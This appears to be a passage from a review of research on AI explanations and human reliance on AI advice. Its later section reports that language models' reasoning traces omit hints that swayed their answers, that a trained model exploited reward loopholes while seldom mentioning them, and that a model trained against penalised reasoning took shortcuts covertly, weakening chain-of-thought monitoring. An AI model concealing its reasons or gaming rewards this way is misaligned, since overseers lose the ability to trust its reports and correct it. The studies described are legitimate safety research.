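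In the second experiment, 153 German property professionals estimated the price per square metre of flats in Frankfurt and Cologne. Bauer and colleagues asked them before and after how much they thought a balcony, the city and the local share of Green voters each added to the price. They modelled each new belief as a mixture:

new belief = a × old belief + (1 − a) × explanation

Here the explanation is the feature's SHAP value. When it pointed in the same direction as the old belief (for example, both had a balcony raising the price), its estimated weight was 0.47. When it pointed the other way, the weight was 0.30. The difference was much larger for beliefs that people held with confidence, 0.45 against 0.15, and was not significant for less confident beliefs.

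Bauer and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence more readily when it supports what one already thinks. The pattern is consistent with this bias, but some of it may be reasonable. An experienced estate agent who doesn't know how good a system is has some reason to doubt it when it contradicts something she knows well.

The professionals also applied what they had learned to a market that the system's explanations had not covered, where it may not have held. They estimated the price of a flat in Chemnitz, a smaller city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market. For a district with few Green voters, those who had seen explanations gave an average of €3,140 per square metre, and those who had seen only predictions gave €5,141. The explanations had changed the first group's judgement, although its estimates were not significantly less accurate.

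### Making people decide first or wait

Designers can also choose when people see advice. Buçinca and colleagues borrowed an idea from medicine, where checklists and compulsory pauses interrupt a doctor's first impression. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI made suggestions with explanations, but it failed to identify the highest-carbohydrate ingredient a quarter of the time.

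Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and some of them also saw how confident the AI was. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think: they made a decision first and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it. The table shows how well participants identified the ingredient to remove.

| | Advice at once | Designs that prompt thinking | No AI |
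|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's choice when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose correctly over all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The three designs reduced over-reliance, with no significant differences between them, but people using them still did much worse on these meals than people without AI. For the complete decision, including the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

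Buçinca and colleagues did not measure under-reliance separately, but their figures suggest that it increased. If people did better when the AI was wrong and about the same overall, they must have done slightly worse when it was right. By a rough calculation, their accuracy on those meals fell from 72% to 67%. Vasconcelos and colleagues also interpret the results this way, and suggest that such designs work by making it harder to rely on the AI.

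According to the experiment's summary, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The group averages only partly support this. People found the three designs significantly more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but their willingness to use them often (3.62 against 3.78) and their trust in the AI (3.72 against 3.91) were not significantly lower. Still, the people who liked and trusted the system most tended to do worst when it was wrong, so a company that chose its design by user ratings might well pick the wrong one.

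The designs also seemed to help some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, participants who enjoy demanding mental work got the complete decision right 11% of the time, up from 2%. For the other participants, the rise from 3% to about 6% was too small to rule out chance.

### Evidence for each option, without a recommendation

A more radical design gives no recommendation. It presents evidence for and against several options and leaves the choice to the user. The doctor would see the evidence for and against antibiotics A and B, but would have no answer to accept without thinking. Fok and Weld say this might keep people from fixing on one option early, though it would take more effort, but they report no test of it.

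When a system presents opposing arguments but gives no advice, people can't over-rely or under-rely on it in the usual sense, because they have no advice to follow or reject. Experiments would have to compare how often people decide correctly and how long they take. The system's choice of evidence could still steer people. Such a system is now much easier to build because language models can write the arguments.

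### Explanations that depend on the user's trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) adapted explanations to the user's current trust in the system. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms, 30 cases each. For each case, they decided alone, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, decided again, learned the right answer, and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

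Both kinds of mistake were related to how much doctors trusted the AI. When the AI contradicted their first diagnosis, doctors with high trust accepted 26% of its wrong answers, while those with less trust accepted 8%. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its right answers, while those with more trust rejected 40%. All of them had made their own diagnosis before seeing the advice, so deciding first is not enough to prevent over-reliance.

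In the adaptive version, users with low trust saw reasons why the AI's answer might be right, and users with high trust saw reasons why it might be wrong. The supporting reasons reduced under-reliance, and the opposing ones reduced over-reliance. The two kinds of mistake combined fell by up to 38%, and accuracy rose by up to 20%. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried forced pauses, which reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance. This result supports what Buçinca and colleagues found about waiting, and it comes from different tasks and a group of participants that included doctors.

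The method depends on knowing how much the user trusts the system. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer this from people's behaviour but could not do it accurately enough, so a working version would have to keep asking users. The method also needs a provider willing to argue against its own product. A company that wanted more people to follow its advice could use only the supporting arguments, and show the best of them to users who had begun to doubt the system, whether or not their doubts were justified.

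## How much an explanation can add to what the user knows

When an explanation fails to improve people's decisions, they may have ignored or misread it, or it may have contained nothing they could use. An experiment that only compares people with and without explanations doesn't show which of these happened. Guo and colleagues therefore begin by calculating how much an ideal user could gain from the information. This user knows how often every piece of evidence occurs with every outcome, and always picks the option with the best expected result. If she can't gain from a piece of information, nobody can gain from its content alone. In their chest X-ray data, LIME and SHAP were less informative than examples of other patients.

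### What a signal is worth

In the X-ray example, a physician decides whether to order a biopsy. Her decision scores 1 if she orders one for a patient with the disease, 0 if she orders one for a patient without it, and 0.5 if she doesn't order one. Suppose 40% of patients have the disease (an invented figure). If this is all she knows, she averages 0.4 by ordering a biopsy for every patient and 0.5 by ordering none, so she orders none.

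Now suppose she has a quick test. Half of the patients test positive, and 70% of those have the disease, compared with 10% of those who test negative. She orders biopsies for those who test positive, which scores 0.7, and none for the others, which scores 0.5. Her average rises to 0.6, so the test is worth 0.1 to her.

In symbols, the value of a signal V is R(V) − R(∅), where

R(V) = E[ max over a of E[u(a, s) | V] ].

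Here, s is the unknown state (whether the patient has the disease), a is the action, and u is the score. R(V) is the best average score someone can get after seeing V, and R(∅) is the best average score they can get without any signal.

A signal that never changes a decision has no value, even if it is informative. If 48% of the patients who tested positive and 32% of those who tested negative had the disease, the physician would still learn something about each patient from the test. But not ordering a biopsy would be the better choice in both groups, so the physician would gain nothing from the test.

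### Why an ideal user needs no explanation

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal user who already has the model's inputs and its prediction. If X stands for the inputs, Ŷ for the prediction and Z for an explanation that depends only on those two, then

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ).

The proof uses a theorem that David Blackwell published in 1953. Signal A is a *garbling* of signal B if someone who has B can produce A without knowing anything more about the state. Garbling can add noise, as *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) explains, so it can never raise the expected score. Blackwell's theorem, which *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) restates, is that B is at least as useful as A in every possible decision exactly when A is a garbling of B.

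Someone who has the inputs and the prediction can run the explanation method herself, and someone who also has the explanation can discard it. The information with the explanation and the information without it are therefore garblings of each other, meaning each can be produced from the other, so neither can be worth more. This holds even for LIME, whose explanations also depend on random draws, because the draws are unrelated to whether the patient is ill.

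By the same argument, the prediction is redundant if the user sees everything the model sees. An ideal physician could work out the exact probability of disease from the pixels of an X-ray, without any software. She would also see the way out of a large maze at once, so the highlighted path that helped real people would not help her. Guo and colleagues conclude that anyone who offers an explanation assumes that users don't get everything out of the data on their own.

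They therefore measure how much an explanation could achieve by the value of the data, R(X) − R(∅). In the X-ray example, this is about 0.12. A physician who would score about 0.5 without looking at the patient's data could score about 0.62, roughly a quarter more, if an explanation helped her use the data perfectly. Because this figure is the same for every explanation method, it shows whether the task leaves room for improvement but not whether LIME or SHAP would achieve it. A real physician could gain more than 0.12 if she had been using the data so badly that she scored below 0.5.

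The number has no clinical meaning. The images and blood tests came from real hospital records, but the biopsy and its scores are imaginary, and the "disease" is an abnormal result on blood tests for heart trouble. Guo and colleagues also had to group similar cases. Every X-ray is unique, so without groups the ideal user would seem to know the outcome of every case in the data.

### Users who lack what the theorem takes for granted

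The theorem is about someone who sees the inputs and knows how they relate to outcomes. A doctor with a few minutes and a drug name on a screen may lack both. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and is right in 95% of type A cases, which make up three quarters of the total, but in only 35% of type B cases. A user who always follows it is right in

0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 80%

of cases. If she learns the type of each case and both rates, she can reverse the advice on type B, and will be right in

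0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.65 = 87.5%.

An explanation that reveals the type can help the user gain 7.5 points even if it depends only on the inputs. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the user either couldn't see the inputs or didn't know that they indicated a type B case.

In this example, neither piece of information helps her without the other. If she knows only the type, she has no reason to treat the two types differently. If she knows only the rates, she does best by always following the system, and stays at 80%. She can learn the rates from disclosure, but the type has to come from an explanation of the particular output. The need for both may be one reason why experiments that add only an explanation often find little effect.

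She also needs a better option than following the system's advice on type B cases. If the system were right in 55% of them, reversing its advice would make her worse off, so knowing the type would help only if she could do better than 55% herself. If she were right in 70% of them on her own, she could decide those cases without the system and reach 88.75% overall. A doctor choosing among five antibiotics can't reverse the advice at all. She may know that a recommendation is poor but not what to replace it with, like the people who knew that the algorithm's dot count was too low.

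Guo and colleagues describe several ways users fall short of the ideal. Someone who perceives the data imprecisely may learn more from a few highlighted features than from the full record, because the features take less effort to use. Someone who understands the evidence but chooses carelessly may use an explanation to judge whether the prediction is right and decide how much to rely on it. An explanation helps someone who has no idea how either the data or the predictions relate to outcomes only if it states how likely the prediction is to be right.

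They also reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, which they did poorly on their own. Highlighting the words that most influenced the model's prediction raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points (uncertainty range 7 to 13), and highlighting random words raised it by 7 (3 to 10). These ranges overlap, so it is unclear how much the choice of words mattered. Random highlights contain no information about a review, but perhaps any highlighting made people read more carefully.

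The other was Bansal and colleagues' experiment with beer and book reviews. The calculation suggests that explanations did not help there because, with one exception, they contained almost no information beyond what people's own judgements already reflected. Guo and colleagues say that their method would have predicted the failure. That is plausible, but they made the calculation after the results were known. A better test would be to use the method to choose an explanation before running an experiment.

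The theorem also covers only questions about the case, such as whether the patient is ill. An explanation drawn from the model's internals can give the user information about the model that an input and an output don't. In a third demonstration, a language model played a human auditor trying to find out whether another model's training data had included toxic comments. The auditor saw a text, that model's continuation of it, and descriptions of patterns that were active inside that model. One description made no difference to the auditor's accuracy, while five raised it by 4 points. An ideal auditor could have learned nearly everything from three. The doctor's questions about how her software works in general and whose interests it serves are also about the model, so the theorem gives no reason to expect explanations to be useless for them.

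### A market of good and bad systems

Disclosure can help a user choose which system to use before she looks at any output. Erlei and colleagues tested this with 330 people, who each made 30 decisions about skin cancer images, loan applications and possibly fake hotel reviews. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Unlike in Akerlof's market, prices did not respond to the shortage of information, and good systems could not withdraw.

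A correct answer earned 30 coins, so a good system brought in 27 coins per decision on average and a bad one 4.5. The researchers assumed that people working alone would be right 55% of the time, or earn 16.5 coins per decision on average.

Some participants knew nothing about the systems, while others saw an accuracy label on each. All good systems had a high label, so a low label always meant a bad system. A third of the bad systems also had a high label. These represented systems that do well in tests but fail on cases unlike those they learned from.

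Suppose 60% of the systems are bad. Without labels, a participant who delegates can only pick at random, and expects

0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 13.5 coins,

which is 3 less than she would earn alone. With labels, she can pick a system with a high one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is good is

P(good | high label) = (0.4 × 1) / (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1/3) = 0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3.

She now expects

2/3 × 27 + 1/3 × 4.5 = 19.5 coins,

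which is 3 more than she would earn alone. So even a label that a third of bad systems carry undeservedly can turn an expected loss of 3 coins into a gain of 3. It can't rescue every market. If 90% of the systems are bad, a high label raises the probability of a good one only from 10% to 25%, and delegating still loses about 6 coins. (The researchers' own table puts this loss at about 5, apparently because it assumes that people are slightly less accurate alone.)

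In the pool with 60% bad systems, participants should have always delegated with labels and never without them to earn the most. Instead, they delegated about equally often in both cases. The labels did help them pick better systems, and participants earned about 24 coins more per ten decisions with labels than without. The gain was 36 coins when 30% of systems were bad and 8 coins when 90% were bad, though the gain of 8 could be due to chance.

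Experience did little to make up for a lack of labels. Participants learned after every decision whether the answer was right, but their estimates of how many systems were bad hardly improved over the 30 rounds. They overestimated the share of bad systems when it was low and underestimated it when it was high.

Another 30 people, in the pool with 90% bad systems, saw both the accuracy of each system and the quality of its data, which was enough to identify the one good system with certainty. These fully informed participants, mentioned earlier, delegated only about 58% of their decisions. This cost them an average of 147 of the 810 coins they could have expected from delegating everything. To justify deciding so often themselves, they would have had to be right 90% of the time, but in earlier studies of these tasks people were right 50% to 60% of the time. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence,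 a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as reasons, but the experiment can't separate them. More information about the systems would not have helped, because these participants already had all of it.

No participant saw an explanation of an output, so the experiment compares different amounts of disclosure, not disclosure with explanation. If a good system is right 90% of the time, a user can't tell from a label which of its answers are wrong. To tell, she needs to know something about the case, and sometimes she knows something that the system doesn't.

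### What only the user knows

The theorem limits what an explanation can add to the data, but a user may also have information of her own, like the doctor who knows that antibiotic A made her patient sick last year. Hemmer, Vössing and colleagues (2022) created such a situation in *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams*. They analysed the answers of 101 people who estimated the prices of 15 houses, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. Everyone saw the facts the AI used: the street, city, size and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. About half also saw a photograph of each house, which the AI did not have.

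| Average error | Without the photo | With the photo |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| People with the AI | $160,095 | $148,009 |

Without the photo, people who worked with the AI did not do significantly better than the AI alone. With the photo they clearly beat it, which people working with an AI usually fail to do. They saw a range showing how uncertain each estimate was, but no explanation of the estimates. The researchers had also stressed that the AI had not seen the photos, a fact about the system that people needed in order to know they had something to add. No group saw the photos without being told this, so the experiment did not measure how much difference telling them made.

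*Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) analysed the same experiment in more detail and found that people still left much of their advantage unused. It compared each participant's own first estimate for each house with the AI's. Always picking the closer estimate would have reduced the AI's average error by $61,970 with the photo and by $42,995 without it. Participants achieved 45% of this reduction with the photo and 34% without. But they also made some of the AI's estimates worse, which cancelled between $11,000 and $13,000 of the reduction and left a net gain of about $15,000 with the photo and $3,000 without. Nobody could have achieved the full reduction, because nobody knows beforehand which estimate is closer, but the harmful changes show that people can have extra information without knowing when it matters.

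A user who doesn't know what the system took into account can also make the opposite mistake and count the same evidence twice. Suppose the doctor leans towards antibiotic A because of the kidney test, and the software recommends A because of the same test. If she treats its advice as independent confirmation, she will be more certain than she should be.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models how a user should combine her evidence with an AI's when the two overlap. Each has a number of clues, and λ is the share of the AI's clues that the user already has. If both have the same number of clues, she should multiply the strength of each side's evidence by 1/(1 + λ) before adding them up. This factor is 1 when there is no overlap, so both sides count in full, and falls to 1/2 when the overlap is complete, because she and the AI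 then have the same evidence.

A user who ignores the overlap gives full weight to both her own evidence and the AI's. If λ is 0.9, this makes her less accurate than she would be alone whenever the AI has less than 80% as many clues as she does. If she gives the AI's evidence only half weight, that threshold falls to 60%. Some distrust of the AI therefore protects her, even though she still ignores the overlap.

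Hemmer and colleagues suggested in 2022 that an explanation listing what the system relied on could show a user whether it had already considered what she knows. But having the list is not enough, since the players in Bauer and colleagues' investment game had one and still counted competitiveness twice.

It is unclear how often double counting does harm in practice. Kong and colleagues applied their model to data from 315 people who answered multiple-choice questions with the help of GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, two language models from 2024. They estimated an overlap of only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. The overlap was highest in mathematics, at about 20%, and close to zero in moral reasoning. Users gave the AI's evidence little more than a quarter of the weight they should have. Their accuracy still rose from 61% to 82%, but those who used GPT-4o scored 3 percentage points lower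 than GPT-4o did alone. The main problem for these users was that they made too little use of the information that GPT-4o had and they lacked.

An explanation could help with this by pointing out what the user has missed. SHAP doesn't do so, since it lists everything that moved the prediction, including what she has already considered. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, changed SHAP so that it measures how much each feature contributes to the information that the prediction adds to people's own judgements. They define this added information as

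R(D, V) − R(D),

where D is the person's own decision and V is the new signal, here the AI's prediction.

In a test of the method, 421 people each estimated the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, before and after seeing an AI's prediction. They saw six facts about each house, but the researchers had relabeled two of them "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and changed their scales. People therefore had these inputs without knowing how they related to the price, a situation the redundancy theorem rules out. When people saw only the predictions of an AI model that used all six facts, their average error fell by 5.96 percentage points. Adding ordinary SHAP values made no real difference (5.88 points). When the screen also highlighted the features from which the model drew information that people lacked, the error fell by 6.94 points.

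A second model used only the four facts that people could interpret and was about as accurate as the first. With this model and the highlights, the error fell by only 5.31 points, compared with an average of 5.96 over all three versions of the screen. The highlights therefore seem to have reduced the improvement when the model had little to add. The researchers created the gap in people's knowledge themselves and present the experiment as a proof of concept.

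Using real hospital data, Guo, Wu and colleagues found that five AI models for reading chest X-rays each contained information about the patients' heart problems that the radiologists' reports lacked, and that the reports contained information each model lacked. People can have difficulty combining information from both sources. In data from 5,524 people who tried to recognise fake videos, people's own judgements captured about 15% of the available information and an AI's predictions about 65%, but the judgements people made after seeing the predictions captured only about 30%. They made less use than the AI did of one clue, a flickering face, which an explanation could have pointed out and they could have checked by watching the video again.

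## Language models that explain themselves, 2022 to 2026

A doctor who gets advice from a language model can ask it why it recommended antibiotic A, and it will reply with a fluent paragraph about her patient. Earlier learned models needed a separate method, such as LIME, to explain their outputs. A language model writes explanations the way it writes everything else. It calculates how likely each possible next word is, given all the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It can therefore produce an explanation on any question with little extra computation, but nothing in the procedure checks the explanation against the calculations that led to the answer.

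### Reasons written before the answer and after it

Developers have models write out their reasoning before they answer because the models then solve more problems. This reasoning trace can affect the answer, since the model generates each word from the words before it. If the trace notes that a patient's kidneys are failing, the model becomes more likely to recommend a drug that spares them. An explanation that a doctor asks for after the answer is post hoc, even though the same model writes it, because it cannot have influenced the answer.

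A trace can still omit the factor that decided the answer. Suppose the doctor mentions that she is leaning towards antibiotic A, and this remark alone tips the model towards A. The trace may work through the kidney test, the patient's allergies and local drug resistance in medically sound steps, and recommend A without mentioning her remark. An explanation written afterwards can differ even more from how the model reached its answer, because the model can construct it from the question and the answer alone. Wick and Thompson's reconstructive explainer could similarly find a clearer route to a conclusion than the one the system had taken.

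MYCIN's explanations came from the same rules as its conclusions, but a language model's explanations have no such link to the computation that produces its answers. Developers mostly train models to give answers that are correct or that people like, and this training gives no extra reward for describing the computation accurately.

Users of commercial chatbots often don't see the model's reasoning trace. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems to be a summary of it. The summary is also generated text and can leave out more information.

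### The hint test

Researchers can't easily establish the real cause of a language model's answer, so they introduce one themselves. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably caused the switch, and an accurate reasoning trace should include that cause.

*CRoS* (2026) sets out a careful version. It uses only questions that the model answers correctly without help, and the hint always suggests a wrong answer, so a switch is unlikely to be a correction the model would have made anyway. The questions are open-ended, which makes it hard to land on the hinted answer by luck. A second model then reads each trace and judges whether it acknowledges the hint's influence. The score is

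acknowledgement rate = switches with an acknowledgement / all switches to the hinted answer.

If a model answers 200 questions correctly, changes its answer on 50 of them after the hint, and acknowledges the hint in 20 of those 50 traces, the rate is 20/50, or 40%. The other 150 questions don't count because the hint made no visible difference.

The method goes back to Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Their cues included a set of worked examples in which the right answer was always option A, and a remark from the user suggesting an answer. Such cues lowered the accuracy of two models of the time by up to 36 percentage points, and only one of the 426 explanations that the researchers read mentioned the cue. The explanations also changed to fit the new answer. For example, when asked whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney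 shooting "from outside the eighteen" was plausible, the model normally explained that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of football. With the cue, it wrote that the phrase was uncommon in football and called the sentence implausible.

Those models wrote short traces because the prompt told them to. By 2025, developers were training "reasoning models" to write long ones. Researchers at Anthropic tested two of them with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Claude's unfaithful traces were longer on average than its faithful ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on tasks with planted loopholes that earned a high score for a wrong answer. The model learned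 to use the loopholes in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six task environments it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (2026) reports higher rates for newer models. It also counted acknowledgements in two ways, by having a language model judge each trace and by searching the trace for matching text:

| Hint | Switches | Acknowledged, by model judge | Acknowledged, by text search |
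|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| The user's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Leaked grading code | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer from unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two counts differ most when the hint is the user's opinion. Nearly every trace referred to the opinion in some way, but the judge found a real acknowledgement in only about half. A trace can note that the user favours A and then argue for A as though the user's preference had no influence. Because the results depend so much on who counts, the rise since 2025 is not proof that models have become more honest. The user's opinion is also the hint that a doctor is most likely to give by accident. When Qwen3.5-27B, one of the models tested, followed the user's opinion, it acknowledged that opinion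 in only 24.2% of cases.

A user who reads only the final answer learns even less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared traces with final answers in 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the result. In 55.4% of cases, the trace mentioned the hint but the answer did not. Both mentioned it in 32.4%, neither did in 11.8%, and only the answer did in 0.5%. So the evidence was often in the trace, which companies tend to summarise or hide. These figures come from keyword searches, which may overstate how much the traces disclose.

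Models also give unfaithful reasoning when nobody plants a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) tested for this with pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models answered yes to both or no to both and gave a plausible argument each time, so at least one of the arguments must have been made up to suit the answer. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 7% for Claude Haiku 3.5, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on. In Anthropic's study, the last two models did not mention most of the hints they used. The results are compatible because paired questions reveal unfaithful reasoning only when a model contradicts itself, and a model can be consistent for reasons it never states.

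A low score on the hint test proves that traces omit causes. The test checks only whether they report one conspicuous cause, which the experimenter put there, so the rest of a trace could be invented even when the score is high. Newer models also follow wrong hints less often than older ones did. This is an improvement, but it leaves fewer cases to count, and those may not be typical.

### Training that teaches a model to leave things out

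Developers who reward or punish what a model writes in its trace change the trace, but may not change the model's behaviour. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a Google training run with a penalty for taking shortcuts, meaning ways to score well on a task without doing it as intended. By mistake, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

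Anyone judging progress by the traces would have thought the training was working. Google cites the episode as a reason it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. This was one run at one company, but the mechanism is general. The same thing could happen if a provider trained a model on users' ratings of its explanations, since users would tend to mark down an explanation that admits to a bad reason.

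Traces are informative partly because models have needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, and this need is shrinking. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's tests, the hardest mathematics problems models can solve this way would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from about 6. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI links this ability to better pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI expects traces to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent.

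### Whether a model has inside information about itself

If a trace can't guarantee a true account, perhaps developers can train a model to give one. Such training would be especially valuable if the model had information about its own workings that outsiders can't easily get. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the idea that models have such information the privileged access hypothesis, and describes self-explaining models as continuing what MYCIN's explanation system began. But MYCIN's programmers gave it a history tree to consult, and nobody built anything similar for language models, so experiments have to test whether they can consult their own workings.

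In the usual experiment, researchers train two models, A and B, on the same facts about A, then ask both new questions about A. If A answers more accurately than B, it must be drawing on something that was not in the training data.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) used three kinds of questions whose answers researchers can establish by intervening in the network. They covered what a feature (a recurring pattern of internal activity) stands for, how replacing part of the internal activity changes the output, and how removing part of the input changes it. On all three, a model trained to explain itself did better than other models trained to explain it, including more capable ones.

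One reservation is that training changes a model, so strictly speaking a retrained copy was describing the original rather than itself. Another is that explainers did better the more they resembled the model they described. This suggests that the advantage comes from similar internals, and that a closely related model might have much of it too.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations help an observer predict what it will do. A second model read the first model's explanation of one answer and used it to predict the first model's behaviour. For comparison, the second model also received an explanation from a model of another family, which had given the same answer but had seen only the first model's inputs and outputs. The first model's own explanations were consistently more useful, even when the outside model was stronger. Some models may have drawn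 on their reasoning traces, which the outside model hadn't seen, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't write traces.

This result is consistent with the hint test, because an explanation can omit an embarrassing cause and still reveal a lot about how the model generally decides. It is encouraging for the doctor, who wants to know how the software will handle her next patient's case. But she would have to make that prediction herself, and the experiment used language models as the readers.

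*Would this change your answer?* (2026) came to the opposite conclusion about privileged access. It trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on claims about their own behaviour and, in separate runs, on claims about each other's. Training made them much better at judging new claims about their own behaviour, even in conversations from a different source. But each model learned to judge the other's behaviour just as well as the other learned to judge its own. Apparently, everything useful was in the record of past behaviour, which is available to anyone who can query the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites another negative result, in which models were no better at guessing their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, than that of other models.

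The positive and negative results come from different tasks, and nobody has yet shown which difference between the tasks matters. The dispute may matter less to a user than it seems. If a model can learn from experiments to report correctly that it would have recommended B if not for the kidney test, the doctor gains the same information whether the explanation draws on the model's internals or on a record of its behaviour. If the explainer needs only the record, an independent company could train it, and the doctor wouldn't have to depend on the provider's account of its own product.

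### Confident readers, sources and contradictions

Most people read a language model's explanation to decide whether the answer is right, not to find out how the network works. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the confidence implied by the model's internal probabilities. People who read the model's usual explanations overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers reworded the explanations so that their tone matched the model's internal confidence, people judged the answers more accurately.

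Length and a confident tone had also swayed the students in Gönül and colleagues' forecasting experiment. This tendency is more of a problem with language models, which can produce a long, confident explanation for anything. The rewording is a simple remedy that doesn't require knowing the model's reasons. It gives users something close to a confidence score in words, and it can work only to the extent that the model's internal probabilities reflect whether its answers are correct.

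Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effect of explanations from that of sources. Their 308 participants answered hard factual questions with the help of an imaginary model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta gave its answer alone, with an explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both. The last column averages participants' accuracy when Theta was right and their accuracy when it was wrong.

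| Theta's reply | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When people saw only Theta's answer, they agreed more with its wrong answers than with its right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of that reduction, raising agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%.

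Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. Among people who received a wrong answer, 65.3% said they would be likely to ask one when the answer came without an explanation or sources, compared with 27.6% when it came with an explanation. Users given an explanation therefore often don't ask the question that would have revealed the mistake.

When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. This fits Fok and Weld's argument about verifiability, but checking may not explain why the sources helped. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one, and careful people may both click more and answer better. The sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, which users can't count on elsewhere. Some participants said the mere presence of links made a reply more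 credible, and a company could exploit that just as easily with bad links.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the 12 for right answers did. For example, when asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, Theta said yes, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. A contradiction is a useful warning because people can notice it without knowing the subject. It becomes less useful as models learn to write more consistently, unless they also become right more often.

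In everyday use, sources have been much rarer than in this experiment. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied 489,283 exchanges between people and chatbots, the latest from October 2025. Among replies that made a checkable claim or recommendation and that the user then took up, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, while 1.33% contained a web address. Users questioned or disputed 28.7% of these replies. The records don't show whether anyone looked things up elsewhere, and some links may have been lost when people exported their conversations, but the gap is far too wide for lost links alone to explain. A reply that begins "according to the guidelines" without a link appears to rest on evidence but gives the doctor no source to open.

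Showing people better evidence doesn't necessarily change what they do. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built *PaperTrail*, an interface for researchers who ask a language model about scientific papers. It splits the model's answer into separate claims, matches each with evidence in the papers, and marks unsupported claims and findings that the answer left out. Twenty-six researchers used both PaperTrail and an ordinary interface with citations to edit text the model had written. They trusted the model less with PaperTrail, but changed its text no more than with ordinary citations. They were short of time, and checking claim by claim was hard work. As in the maze experiments, people seem to have weighed the effort of checking against the benefit, and this time decided that checking wasn't worth it.

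### Reasoning traces as evidence for users

Palod and colleagues compared traces with other explanations in an experiment with users who could hardly check the answers themselves. They recruited high-school graduates, about 25 for each version, and gave them problems from the entrance examination for India's leading engineering colleges. The graduates knew enough mathematics, physics and chemistry to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

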